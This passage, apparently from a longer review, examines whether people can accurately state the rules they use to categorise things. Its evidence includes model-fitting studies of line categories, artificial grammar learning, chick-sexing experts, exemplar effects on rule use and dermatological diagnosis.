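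They had a better reason in their 2015 paper. In related experiments with other materials, people who sorted by overall similarity were able to say so. This suggests people can describe a strategy that isn't a rule, though judging overall similarity may be easier to notice than weighing length against steepness.

Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2017) added evidence from brain imaging in a shorter conference paper, also called *Due process in dual process*. In a 2016 study, people learning information-integration categories showed more activity than rule learners in regions that researchers associate with explicit thinking. This counts against the idea that the information-integration learners had stopped thinking explicitly. It does not show that they were following the rules they would later have stated, because a person can test rules without success while another process produces the answers.

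Mislabelling is plausible because the diagonal model is flexible. Its boundary can lie at any angle, so it includes every one-dimensional rule as a special case. It can also approximate a conjunction, since a diagonal across a corner divides many of the lines the same way. Edmunds and colleagues suspected that it was capturing rule users whom no other model fitted well.

The way researchers set up the model can make a diagonal label even more likely. When Ashby and colleagues analysed information-integration categories in their 2002 study, they fixed the slope and intercept at the correct values, which left one parameter instead of three and reduced the AIC penalty by 4 points. They reported using the more flexible version for rule-based categories. These choices will make more people seem to have used the strategy the researchers expected.

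Edmunds and colleagues used Akaike weights to see how securely the models had identified people's strategies. For each person, they compared only the conjunction and the diagonal. With rule-based categories, the probability that the conjunction was the better description was 0.64 after feedback training and 0.67 after observation. With information-integration categories, which were meant to produce diagonal strategies, the probability that the diagonal was better was 0.30 after feedback training and 0.38 after observation, so the conjunction was more probable there too.

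That result weakens confidence in the diagonal labels but does not show that they were wrong. The probabilities summarise a whole condition, and 18 of the 40 people with information-integration categories gave answers that best fitted a one-dimensional rule. The weights for those 18 do not show how narrow the diagonal's advantage was among the 13 people it fitted best. Listing each person's weights beside their report would have been more informative.

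### More models and more revealing lines

Fitting a wider range of models might identify people's rules more reliably, but only if the models predict different responses to the items. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) used a wider range of models and items that better distinguished them. They taught 62 psychology students four categories of lines. Two crossing diagonals separated the categories on a graph of length and orientation, so short lines were mostly A, steep lines B, long lines C and flat lines D.

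After 400 training trials with feedback, the students classified 249 more lines. About half were familiar. The other 125 were new and came mainly from the corners of the graph, where there had been almost no training lines, with some from the centre. The only feedback students received on the new lines was the word "Okay".

The corners are useful because different strategies lead to different answers there. If a line is both very short and very steep, someone with the separate rules "short is A" and "steep is B" has two conflicting answers and must guess. Their guesses will be scattered across the whole corner. Someone who goes by similarity to typical members of each category will favour A in the part of the corner closer to the typical A, and B in the part closer to the typical B.

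Donkin and colleagues fitted 14 rule-based models, 12 information-integration models and one guessing model to each student's answers. They counted a student as a clear case only if one class of model had a probability above 0.9. The table compares their main analysis, which used BIC, with a version that used AIC.

| | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly information-integration | 30 | 18 |
| Clearly rule-based | 18 | 34 |
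| Unclear | 14 | 10 |

The researchers would have classified 89% of the students as using information integration if they had followed the usual method, which uses few models, only the training lines and no category for unclear cases. In their main analysis, they classified 48% this way. Accuracy on the familiar lines would not have distinguished the rule users, who averaged 76% correct, from the others, who averaged 79%.

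Several students' answers looked like scattered guesses in the corners, as conflicting rules would produce. Those patterns are more persuasive than the totals, which reverse when the researcher changes the penalty for extra parameters. Donkin and colleagues also checked whether their large set of rules could fit any pattern of answers. They simulated 62 students who classified lines by similarity to a typical member of each category, and the analysis identified none of them as rule users.

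The study by Donkin and colleagues makes mislabelling more believable in the experiment by Edmunds and colleagues, where people sorted only lines from the trained categories. But Donkin and colleagues did not collect verbal reports or claim that people could put all of the study's rule-based models into words. The study also provides some support for COVIS, since by the main analysis nearly half the students clearly did something other than follow a rule.

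### Simulated learners whose strategies are known

With real people, a researcher has only a report and a fitted model, and cannot use either to prove the other wrong. Edmunds and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 with *model recovery*, the kind of check that Morris and colleagues later ran on their simulated decision-makers. The method has three steps:

1. Simulate learners who follow a known strategy, and add noise so that they make mistakes.
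2. Fit the usual models to their answers, as if they were real participants.
3. Count how often the best-fitting model is the one that produced the answers.

Edmunds and colleagues simulated 500 learners for each of three strategies and gave them all the same 400 items from a published information-integration category. They set each strategy's boundary where it would be most accurate, varied the noise, and chose the best-fitting model by BIC.

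| Strategy the simulated learner used | Labelled one-dimensional | Labelled conjunction | Labelled diagonal | Labelled random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Conjunction | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Diagonal | 5% | 6% | 83% | 6% |

More than a third of the learners who used a conjunction appeared to be using a diagonal. A diagonal label is therefore less reliable when conjunctions are more common. About 31% of diagonal labels will belong to people who used a conjunction if the two strategies are equally common, and about 58% will if conjunctions are three times as common as diagonals.

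We can use these error rates to examine the 12 people with information-integration categories who said they had used a conjunction. If all 12 were telling the truth, their labels should be spread roughly as in the simulation:

| Best-fitting model | People who reported a conjunction | Expected if all 12 used one |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 1 | 1.7 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 5.8 |
| Diagonal | 6 | 4.6 |

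The numbers are close, so the labels give no reason to think that any of these people misdescribed their strategy. But twelve people are too few to rule out that a few of them used a diagonal. The error rates may also differ in the real experiment. It used AIC and a conjunction model with fewer parameters, which should make conjunctions easier to identify. But each person sorted only 60 lines in the final test, which makes every strategy harder to identify.

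The reports of one-dimensional rules look less accurate. In the simulations, model fitting almost always identified such rules correctly, but it assigned one to only eight of the 14 people with information-integration categories who reported one. AIC's smaller penalty could explain some of the other six. An unnecessary parameter lowers the AIC by chance about 16% of the time, which would give about two false diagonal labels among 14 people, and two people did receive that label. The remaining four people's answers best fitted a conjunction. Some of them may have been mislabelled too, but others may have named the feature they used most and left out the other, which would make their reports incomplete rather than invented.

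Model recovery was also unreliable when the correct category depended on only one feature, such as length. The analysis labelled 98% of simulated learners who used a diagonal boundary as one-dimensional. The best diagonal for such categories is nearly vertical, so it gives almost the same answers as a cutoff on length, and BIC favours the simpler model. If a person using such a boundary said "I mostly went by length, but steepness mattered a little", a researcher would wrongly conclude that they had imagined the role of steepness.

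In a final simulation, Edmunds and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of a 2014 experiment by J. David Smith and colleagues without any implicit strategies. Smith's team had found that delaying feedback until the end of a group of six items did not impair rule learning but prevented people from learning information-integration categories. The decision-bound analysis had labelled 16 of the 21 people who learned these categories with immediate feedback as using a diagonal boundary.

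Edmunds and colleagues used trial and error to choose simulated learners whose accuracy and labels resembled the published ones. All 16 of the simulated learners with diagonal labels had in fact used a conjunction. Smith's team had not included a conjunction among their models, so the analysis could not have labelled these learners correctly.

This shows what could have happened. The researchers chose the learners to match the results, so it gives no estimate of how many real participants were using rules. It does show that neither the accuracy figures nor the usual strategy labels are enough to establish that people were using something they could not describe.

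Edmunds and colleagues recommended that future studies use more varied test items, include a conjunction model, collect verbal reports and run their own recovery simulations. They also suggested that if two models fit a person's answers about equally well, researchers should prefer the one that agrees with the person's report. This is sensible for finding out what strategies people use, but a researcher who does it cannot then use the chosen model to test whether the report was accurate, because the report helped to choose the model.

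### The case for an implicit system

The best evidence for an implicit system comes from swapping the response keys, and it does not depend on decision-bound labels. The swap should hardly affect people who have learned a rule such as "blue shapes are A", but it should disrupt people who have learned to press a particular key when they see a certain kind of item. Roeder and Ashby (2016), in *What is Automatized during Perceptual Categorization?*, cite four studies in which swapping the keys disrupted people who had recently learned information-integration categories more than those who had learned rule-based ones, though the difference disappeared after very long practice.

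Robert Nosofsky and colleagues (2005) argued for a simpler explanation, that information-integration categories are just more complex. They found that swapping the response keys could also disrupt people who had learned a difficult conjunctive rule. Crossley, Paul and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Declarative Strategies Persist Under Increased Cognitive Load* by matching the difficulty of the two kinds of category.

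The items were coloured shapes that varied in four features, including background colour and the number of shapes. In the information-integration task, three of the four features mattered, and an item belonged to category A if at least two of them had the value associated with A. In the most difficult rule-based task, the category depended on the combination of two features. For example, large blue shapes and small yellow ones might be in A, and small blue shapes and large yellow ones in B.

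Participants practised until they had given 12 correct answers in a row. The researchers then swapped the keys, told participants about the swap, and displayed the new labels on the screen. Participants had to give 12 correct answers in a row again, and the researchers measured how much the swap disrupted performance by counting the trials they took beyond the minimum of 12.

The two tasks took about equally long to learn, but people recovered from the swap much more slowly in the information-integration task. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. People who had learned rules usually recovered in close to the minimum number of trials. Crossley and colleagues also had participants learn categories while remembering pairs of numbers. If complexity caused the slow recovery, this added demand should have slowed it further, but it did not.

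The experiment is good evidence that difficulty alone does not explain why swapping keys harms performance, but it is less conclusive about complexity. Without the number task, people recovered somewhat more slowly from a swap after learning the hardest rule than after learning simpler ones, and the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Crossley and colleagues also failed to reproduce the harm that Nosofsky's team had found with a conjunction. They suggested that Nosofsky's participants had done worse because they had to remember the new key positions, which were not shown on the screen. Crossley's team excluded 15 of the 32 people given the hardest rule, mostly for poor performance on the number task, although they report that other ways of choosing whom to include gave the same pattern.

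Nobody asked these participants to explain what they had done. If they had learned to associate items with key presses, we would expect some of them to explain it poorly. But the category could be described in a short sentence, "A if it has at least two of these three features", and some participants might have been able to say it, or to report a simpler rule that they had used at first. A slow recovery from swapped keys shows that part of what someone learned was tied to the response, but they may still have been able to describe which items they called A.

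Researchers also disagree about whether the wider evidence requires two systems. In 2015 Edmunds and colleagues plotted accuracy on rule-based categories against accuracy on information-integration categories at each stage of training. The points for both types of training appeared to lie on a single rising curve, as they would if one process determined performance on both kinds of category. Researchers have since disputed the use of *state-trace analysis*, the formal version of this method. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, argued that an analysis of this kind by Stephens, Matzke and Hayes had provided no evidence for or against either view. *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* (2020), a reply to Ashby, defended their conclusion that a single psychological variable could account for many of the results used to support two-system theories.

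Resolving the dispute over whether people have one learning system or two would not establish how accurate their reports are. A person with one system could still forget or misdescribe a strategy, and a person with two could accurately describe the verbal system's strategy while that system was in control.

A more direct test would combine the methods. People could learn an information-integration category, describe their strategy, classify new lines from the corners of the graph, and then continue with the response keys swapped. If those who reported a conjunction classified the corner lines as a conjunction would and adjusted quickly to the swap, there would be good reason to believe their reports. If their answers in the corners followed a diagonal and the swap disrupted them, they would more likely have misdescribed their strategy.

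Roark and Chandrasekaran (2023), in *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had 93 people learn rule-based and information-integration categories of sounds in separate sessions at least a week apart. After each session, they asked participants how they had decided which sounds belonged together. They published the answers online but did not analyse them. Other researchers could use these answers to check whether a person who reports a rule accurately in one session gives a poor report in the other.

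## Whether another person can classify from the stated rule

To test a stated rule without fitting a model, researchers can give it to an untrained partner and ask them to classify from it. If the partner does well, the words contain enough information for the task. Unlike a matched observer, the partner does not have to guess anyone's reasons. Researchers also use this test to score the describability of machine-made categories.

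A partner may also do better than chance without any instructions, so the researcher needs to know how well untrained people classify before they read the rule.

### Letter strings with hidden rules

Much of the research on rules that people supposedly cannot state uses artificial grammar learning, which the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. People look at or memorise strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules produced them. The experimenter then tells them that the rules exist, but not what they are, and asks them to judge whether new strings follow them.

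The rules are usually a map of numbered points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is grammatical if its letters trace a path from the starting point to an end point. The table describes a small invented grammar.

| Current point | Letter | Next point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M | 2 |
| 1 (start) | V | 3 |
| 2 | T | 2 again |
| 2 | V | End |
| 3 | X | 2 |
| 3 | T | End |

MTTV is grammatical in this system. The M leads to point 2, each T returns there, and the V ends the string. MXVT is ungrammatical because no arrow from point 2 is labelled X. MTTV is also grammatical, and MXVT ungrammatical, in a larger grammar that Perruchet describes in *Implicit learning*. That grammar also allows longer strings such as VXVRXVT.

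Dienes and Scott (2005) write in *Measuring unconscious knowledge* that, after a few minutes of training, people can classify about 65% of new strings correctly with some grammars, compared with 50% by guessing. Reber's participants could say little about the rules, and he concluded that they had learned the grammar unconsciously.

Other psychologists made similar claims about quite different tasks. *Synthetic grammar learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) describes an experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which people imagined running a city's transport department. They learned to adjust the time between buses until each bus carried a target number of passengers, but they could not state the function that linked the time between buses to the number of passengers.

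In both cases, the researchers compared what people said with the correct rule, but people can judge strings fairly well without knowing that rule. In the small grammar above, an M never comes before an X, so anyone who has noticed this can reject MXVT. Perruchet and Pacteau found that people's explicit knowledge of which letter pairs were allowed seemed sufficient to explain how well they classified.

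Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, questioned the evidence for unconscious rule learning more widely. They required a test of awareness to cover the information people had actually used. Newell and Shanks later set a similar requirement with their criterion of relevance.

### Marking the letters behind a judgment

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, had 50 students study grammatical strings and then judge new ones, along with 15 controls. For each string they judged, the students also marked the letters that made it acceptable or unacceptable to them.

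Each mark can be treated as a rule and applied to all the test strings. Suppose someone accepts MTTV and marks the MT at the beginning. If ten test strings begin with MT and seven of them are grammatical, the rule "strings that begin with MT are grammatical" has a validity of 0.7. A person whose marks have an average validity of 0.65 should classify about 65% of the strings correctly by following them. If the person gets 65% right, the marks account for all of that accuracy without any unconscious knowledge of the grammar.

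Dulany and colleagues found this kind of match, with the students' reported rules predicting their judgments "without significant residual". Each student seemed to have their own set of rules, which covered only some strings and were often imperfect. On this account, the students were aware of the rules they were using, which differed from those the experimenters had built into the strings.

Reber and two colleagues objected in 1985 that the students might have judged the strings unconsciously and then guessed at a justification. This is a serious problem for the method because even random marks could have some validity. Someone who has just accepted a grammatical string and marks part of it at random will tend to mark letters that are common in grammatical strings.

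In their reply, *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) simulated people who guessed their justifications. They calculated that about once in 10 billion attempts, guessing would produce a relationship like the one they had found. They also defended asking people at the moment of judgment rather than relying on later recall.

The simulation is good evidence against the idea that people marked letters arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that someone accepted a string without knowing why and, when asked for a reason, marked MT because it looked familiar. The mark would correctly identify the letters that had influenced the judgment, even though the person had not been following a conscious rule about them.

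### Instructions for an unseen partner

When people mark the letters they consider important in a string, the string is still there to prompt them. Robert Mathews and colleagues set a harder test in 1989. Their participants practised telling grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones and got feedback on their answers. At intervals they stopped to record instructions for an unseen partner. Untrained partners then tried the task using those instructions.

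The partners did better than chance, so the learners had put some useful knowledge into words. As the learners gained practice, their instructions became more useful and their partners' accuracy rose, but it remained lower than the learners' own.

Some of the remaining gap may well reflect knowledge that the learners could not put into words, but some may reflect rules they failed to recall. If they had collections of small rules like those that Dulany and colleagues described, they would have had to remember dozens of them with no particular string to remind them. A learner might forget to mention that strings never contain MX and still recognise it as a mistake when it appeared. A request for general instructions could therefore fail Newell and Shanks's standard of sensitivity, because it could miss knowledge that a person was able to report.

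Part of the gap may also have come from the partners, who had to interpret another person's wording, remember the rules and decide what to do when two rules conflicted. Someone who had practised the task would have found this easier, even with the same rules. Researchers could estimate how much of the gap came from the partners by giving them instructions known to be complete.

The learners in this experiment got better at both the task and describing it, at least over the amount of practice they had. People sometimes assume instead that a skill becomes harder to describe as it becomes more automatic, as Slovic suggested about stockbrokers.

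### Knowing that a string is right and knowing why

A partner can classify strings from the rule "reject anything with MX in it", but not from "it just looked wrong". Dienes and Scott developed a way to find out how often people could give only the second kind of report. They distinguished *structural knowledge*, which is knowledge of what the training strings were like, from *judgment knowledge*, which is knowledge that a particular string is or isn't like them. A native speaker often knows that a sentence is grammatical without knowing what makes it so. In such cases, the speaker's judgment knowledge is conscious but their structural knowledge is not.

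In the first of their two experiments, 25 people copied out strings from one of two grammars and then judged 58 test strings twice. The strings that were grammatical for people trained on one grammar were ungrammatical for people trained on the other, so nobody could do well just by choosing strings that looked natural. After each judgment, people said what it was based on:

| Answer | What it meant | Knew the string was right or wrong? | Knew why? |
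|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | They could have flipped a coin | No | No |
| Intuition | They had some confidence but no idea why | Yes | No |
| Rules | They had used a rule that they could state if asked | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | They remembered a training string or part of one | Yes | Yes |

(People could also say that they had relied on knowledge from before the experiment, but nobody did.)

People classified 64% of the strings correctly. They attributed 81% of their judgments to guessing or intuition and 19% to rules or memory. Among the 15 people who gave enough answers of both kinds to compare, accuracy was 65% for guessing or intuition and 76% for rules or memory. Accuracy was above chance even for the judgments that people called guesses.

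A second experiment with 80 people tested whether these answers corresponded to real differences in how people judged. Half the participants tried to work out the rules while studying the strings, and half only memorised them. Within each group, half also called out random numbers in time with a metronome. Neither the instructions nor the number task detectably affected overall accuracy. But calling out numbers reduced the share of judgments that people attributed to rules or memory from 49% to 40%. Among people who were searching for rules, it also made those judgments less accurate. Guesses and intuitions were around 60% accurate in all four groups.

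A distraction affected only the judgments that people said they could explain, which is good evidence that their answers meant something. The evidence that people knew things when they thought they were guessing is weaker. Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, and their average rating for a "guess" was 56%. Dienes and Scott acknowledge that some people may have used the word loosely. When people called a judgment a guess and rated their confidence at exactly 50%, they were right 57% of the time, which was significantly better than chance, but only by seven percentage points.

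The experiments also did not test whether people could state a rule when they claimed to have used one. Kemény's results with children are a reason not to accept such claims without testing them. The adults who judged letter strings may at least have been following something. In the first experiment, people who cited rules or memory both times they judged a string were more likely to make the same mistake twice than people who cited guessing or intuition both times. Consistently applying a wrong rule would have that effect, but only ten people gave enough answers for this comparison.

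If most judgments in this task rest on intuition, we would expect a partner to classify less accurately than the person who wrote the instructions, even if the instructions are honest and thorough. The results also complicate the dispute between Dulany and Reber, because a mark under two letters looks the same whether the person followed a rule about them or had a feeling about the whole string and then looked for its source. Researchers could separate these cases by asking people to choose one of Dienes and Scott's answers before marking each string. If the marks predicted intuitive judgments as well as rule-based ones, people would be able to find the source of a feeling they could not explain when they had it.

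### Sorting day-old chicks

Letter strings are artificial, and people in these experiments rarely practise for more than a few hours. Psychologists and philosophers often cite chick sexing as a real skill that supposedly can't be put into words. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as possible, but the obvious differences, such as the rooster's comb, take a month to appear. Professional sexers therefore examine a bump about the size of a pinhead, called the bead, inside the newly hatched chick's vent. They look for about half a second and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

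Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find a rule and teach it to novices. They started with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They had him circle the important area on 18 photographs, nine of each sex. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was a reliable sign.

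They then showed the photographs to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing. Some of these novices judged the photographs, read a sheet of instructions for about a minute, and judged the photographs again in a different order. The sheet explained how to find the bead and described male beads as round like a ball or watermelon, and female beads as either flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. It included sketches of each. Five professional sexers, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, judged the same photographs.

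| | Correct, counting all pictures equally | Correct, allowing for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice does not explain the improvement. Sixteen novices judged the pictures twice without reading the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. A baseline score before instruction also matters, because many novices had already guessed that a prominent bead meant a male, which is often true.

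The novices would not have outperformed the professionals in a hatchery. They had not learned to handle a chick, whereas professionals can make a live chick's bead easier to read by varying their finger pressure. The photographs also came from a 1941 article on rare and difficult types. Still, a minute of instruction enabled the novices to make a visual judgment that nobody had explained so simply to the professionals. None of the five professionals could remember being shown diagrams like these. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results.

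The results therefore suggest that this skill can be put into words, at least for most chicks. They are less informative about whether the experts could have stated the rule themselves. Some sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is close to the rule on the sheet. But the researchers themselves identified the contrast by comparing the pictures, and they knew where to look only because Carlson had circled the place. The sheet also relied partly on drawings. A partner working from a sexer's unaided description might have done much worse.

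### Whether the experts used the rule

Biederman and Shiffrar also compared which pictures the novices and the professionals got wrong. Before instruction, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals'. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups now found mostly the same pictures difficult.

That is about as close a match as the data allowed, because average scores from five professionals are not very stable. When the researchers randomly divided the professionals into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at only 0.57. A standard calculation from that figure suggests that the professionals' averages could correlate at most at about 0.85 with a perfectly reliable measure of the same thing.

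The shared mistakes suggest that the bead's shape influenced the professionals too. In one photograph of a female chick, the camera angle made an inward-curving bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. But a sexer who compared the picture with remembered chicks might have made the same mistake, because the bead looked like many males' beads.

The professionals said that they looked at the bead, but also that they matched each chick to a "type". One said there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. On average, they estimated that it took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, and several said they had needed the extra time to learn all the types. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers probably rely on types for the rare chicks whose beads are hard to read. If so, the rule on the sheet describes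 only part of what the experts do, even though it was enough for novices to match the experts on these pictures.

Another of their examples shows that a rule can pass the partner test even if the person who stated it doesn't classify by it. They adapted a rule from army training materials for telling NATO tanks from those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. If the rear of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. Anyone who reads that rule can sort their seven drawings of tanks correctly. But they suggest that an experienced observer might recognise a Leopard, a NATO tank, more quickly by the grill at its rear. If that observer wrote the turret rule for new recruits, the recruits would sort the tanks correctly, even though the observer recognises a Leopard by its grill.

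If a partner can classify correctly from a stated rule, the rule therefore contains enough information, but the person who stated it may not have used it. A partner's failure doesn't show that the person lacks self-insight, because they may have accurately described a poor strategy, like the learner who sorted lines by length alone.

Researchers can learn more by also comparing the partner's answers with the author's own. If the rule accurately describes what the author did, the partner should reproduce even the author's mistakes. Edmunds and colleagues requested instructions for copying a participant's answers, which would suit this comparison. It would work best with items on which plausible rules disagree, such as the lines in the corners of Donkin and colleagues' graph. Even if the partner matched every answer, the author might have worked out the rule only after classifying the items.

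## People who state the correct rule but also classify by remembered examples or habit

A person can state the correct rule and sincerely follow it, yet still be influenced by something the rule leaves out, such as a remembered example or habit. Comparing the stated rule with the correct one won't reveal this, and comparing it with the person's answers may not either, because most of the answers will agree with the rule. To detect the other influence, researchers need items for which it and the rule favor different answers.

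### Builders and Diggers

In an experiment published in 1991, the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks told people at the start the rule for classifying drawings of imaginary animals. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a Digger (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006, *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*).

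People practised the rule on eight drawings of animals and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots. For half of the new animals, this changed the category. For example, a two-legged, angular animal is a Builder if it has spots but a Digger if it doesn't, even though the spotless version still looks much like the Builder from practice. A two-legged, round animal is a Digger with or without spots, so its resemblance to the practised animal suggests the right category.

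The rule gives the right answer for every twin, so people who used only the rule should have done about equally well whether or not a twin's resemblance to a remembered example was misleading. Allen and Brooks found that people were slower or less accurate when the resemblance was misleading.

Thibaut and Gelaes pointed out that the two kinds of twin were not equally easy to classify, even for someone using only the rule. A person who checks the legs and then the body can stop if the animal has two legs and a round body, but must also check the spots if it has two legs and an angular body. Half of the helpful twins also had all three Builder features or none, so all their features fit the correct category.

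In their own experiments, Thibaut and Gelaes changed the order of the features in the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks. Participants practised for 40 trials with feedback, and a sheet showing the rule stayed in view throughout. In the first experiment, the twins again differed in their spots. In the second, they differed in body shape, and a separate group of students judged that this made them look more alike.

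| | Helpful resemblance | Misleading resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Twins with different spots: errors | 6% | 10% |
| Twins with different spots: typical response time | 1.52 seconds | 1.58 seconds |
| Twins with different body shapes: errors | 3% | 45% |
| Twins with different body shapes: typical response time | 1.64 seconds | 2.27 seconds |

The differences in the first experiment were not statistically significant, so some of the original effect may have come from the unequal number of checks, but that can't explain the second experiment. The misleading animals differed from the others in that a similar animal had belonged to the other category. They were not just harder to draw a conclusion about, since people had done about equally well on the practised versions of both kinds.

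Someone who went only by resemblance would have classified every misleading twin wrongly, so the 45% error rate could be an average of some people who mostly followed the rule and others who mostly went by resemblance. But in the second experiment, correct answers took about 0.6 seconds longer when a remembered animal pointed to the wrong answer, which suggests that memory affected people even when they followed the rule. The samples were small, with 20 people for the errors and 14 for the times, and each person saw only two animals of each kind in this comparison. Including the other animals gave almost the same result.

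If a researcher had asked these people for their rule, they could have read the correct one off the sheet. A partner who had the same sheet but had never seen the practised animals would have had no reason to make so many mistakes on the misleading twins, so the rule would have predicted the partner's answers better than the answers of the person who stated it.

### What people noticed about their mistakes

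In the doctoral thesis *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen used similar animals and asked people why they had made mistakes. They usually realised at once that an answer was wrong, so they had not forgotten the rule or given up on it. Allen suggested they may have been using it to check their answers. But fewer than half considered that resemblance to earlier animals might have caused their errors, even when they had tried hard to be accurate and taken much longer to answer.

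For the others, reporting only the rule would have left something out. Those who mentioned resemblance may not have noticed its effect at the time, and may instead have recognised the animal after the mistake and worked out what had probably happened. Even people who did not think of resemblance when looking for a cause might not have denied it if asked directly.

### Whether the rule encouraged people to use resemblance

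Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, also objected that a rule requiring two features out of three might encourage people to judge by similarity in general, because it amounts to saying that a Builder is anything similar enough to an ideal Builder. They added that the rule is fairly complicated, so people might fall back on memory when they find it hard to apply.

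The researchers tested rules without this structure. Some students had to accept any shape with an upside-down triangle at the sides. Others had to accept only shapes with the triangle, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. The researchers varied how closely new shapes resembled the practice examples. For shapes that satisfied the rule, they did this by changing only features the rule did not mention.

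With the one-feature rule, resemblance to the examples had no detectable effect on how quickly or accurately people accepted these shapes. With the three-feature rule, people wrongly rejected 4.6% of the shapes that closely resembled the examples and 6.1% of those that did not. They also took longer to judge the less similar shapes, by 110 milliseconds in the first block of trials and 37 milliseconds in the last. The effect was much smaller than with the animals, but it occurred with a rule that was not about similarity.

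Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, reported four more experiments with perfectly reliable rules. They concluded that people could not consciously prevent resemblance from affecting them. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, tested whether people instead sometimes choose to rely on remembered examples. Their computer model selected on each trial between applying the rule and recalling an example, depending on which had worked better. With feedback, the model learned to use the rule more often, and the effect of resemblance shrank. People given feedback made fewer errors than people given none, but resemblance had a larger effect on their response times.

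This counts against that model, though people might combine the rule and the examples in some other deliberate way. Allen also found that people had some control over their use of resemblance, because they adjusted when earlier experience pointed to the wrong answer for nearly all the items. People may be able to stop remembered examples from determining their answers but not from delaying them.

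The words in a rule can also mean something more specific to the person stating it than to others. Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, found that familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking features that satisfied the rule equally well. This happened whether people had worked out the rule themselves or were given it at the start. Someone who says "Builders have spots" may therefore respond most strongly to the kind of spots they have seen before, and a partner could not tell this from the word "spots".

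### Similar cases in the diagnosis of skin conditions

Brooks and colleagues found similar effects in medicine, where students learn explicit rules for diagnosis but also see many examples. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) studied people learning rules for diagnosing skin conditions. The particular examples used in teaching substantially affected how accurately the learners diagnosed later cases.

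In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) found that hospital residents and general practitioners diagnosed a skin disorder more accurately if they had earlier seen a similar-looking case of it. A different-looking case of the same disorder helped less. Either case might bring the disorder to mind, so this difference suggests that the resemblance itself helped. The doctors also chose from a list that always included the correct diagnosis, so they did not need a reminder of its name.

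The effect was still present after two weeks. It also did not depend on the doctors' method of diagnosis, which ranged from giving a quick first impression to arguing for alternative diagnoses before choosing. A doctor who had considered those arguments could have cited them to explain the diagnosis. That explanation might have been sincere and medically correct but left out the earlier patient whose rash looked the same.

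The doctors may have known that an earlier case helped them, since a doctor may clearly remember a patient from two weeks ago and mention the resemblance. However, *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* describes much of this matching as rapid and unconscious. It estimates that resemblance to a specific case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of skin conditions, so rules and general medical knowledge could still account for much of the rest.

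Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made a significant share of their mistakes on pictures that residents found fairly easy. If experts had simply mastered more complicated rules, their remaining mistakes should have been mostly on difficult pictures. The researchers thought the experts might have confused some easy cases with similar ones they had seen before.

Doctors can also change how much they rely on resemblance. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that medical students who had not begun clinical training diagnosed better when they used a similarity-based strategy, especially for unusual cases, while residents did better with an analytic one. The study included only 12 students, so this difference needs more evidence.

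Policy capturing would probably miss this kind of influence. The regressions on the Plymouth doctors' prescriptions included weights for cholesterol and diabetes, but could not include a weight for a patient one doctor remembered. Decisions influenced by such a memory would look inconsistent, and neither the fitted weights nor the doctor's stated weights would reveal the cause.

### What becomes automatic after thousands of trials

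Practice can also change how a person applies a rule, even if their answers stay the same. In *On what it means to automatize a rule*, Kovacs and Ashby (2022) ran two experiments totaling about 633,000 trials to find out what people have learned once they can classify automatically.

In the first experiment, 29 students classified striped discs that varied in the width and angle of their stripes. The students had to learn from feedback that discs with shallow stripes were A and those with steep stripes were B. They each completed 8,400 trials over 14 days. By the end they were over 90% accurate, and their typical response time had fallen from about 700 to 580 milliseconds.

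On the fifteenth day, the students saw new discs that they could classify by the same rule. For one group, the stripes had new widths but familiar angles. For the other, they had familiar widths but new angles, which were more extreme and therefore easier to tell apart. Kovacs and Ashby used two standard tests of whether the students were still responding automatically:

- The students classified discs while remembering the sizes and values of two digits. This should hardly affect an automatic response, but it should slow down someone who has to think about the rule.
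- The researchers swapped the response keys, told the students, and showed the new positions on the screen. This should disrupt a habit of pressing a particular key.

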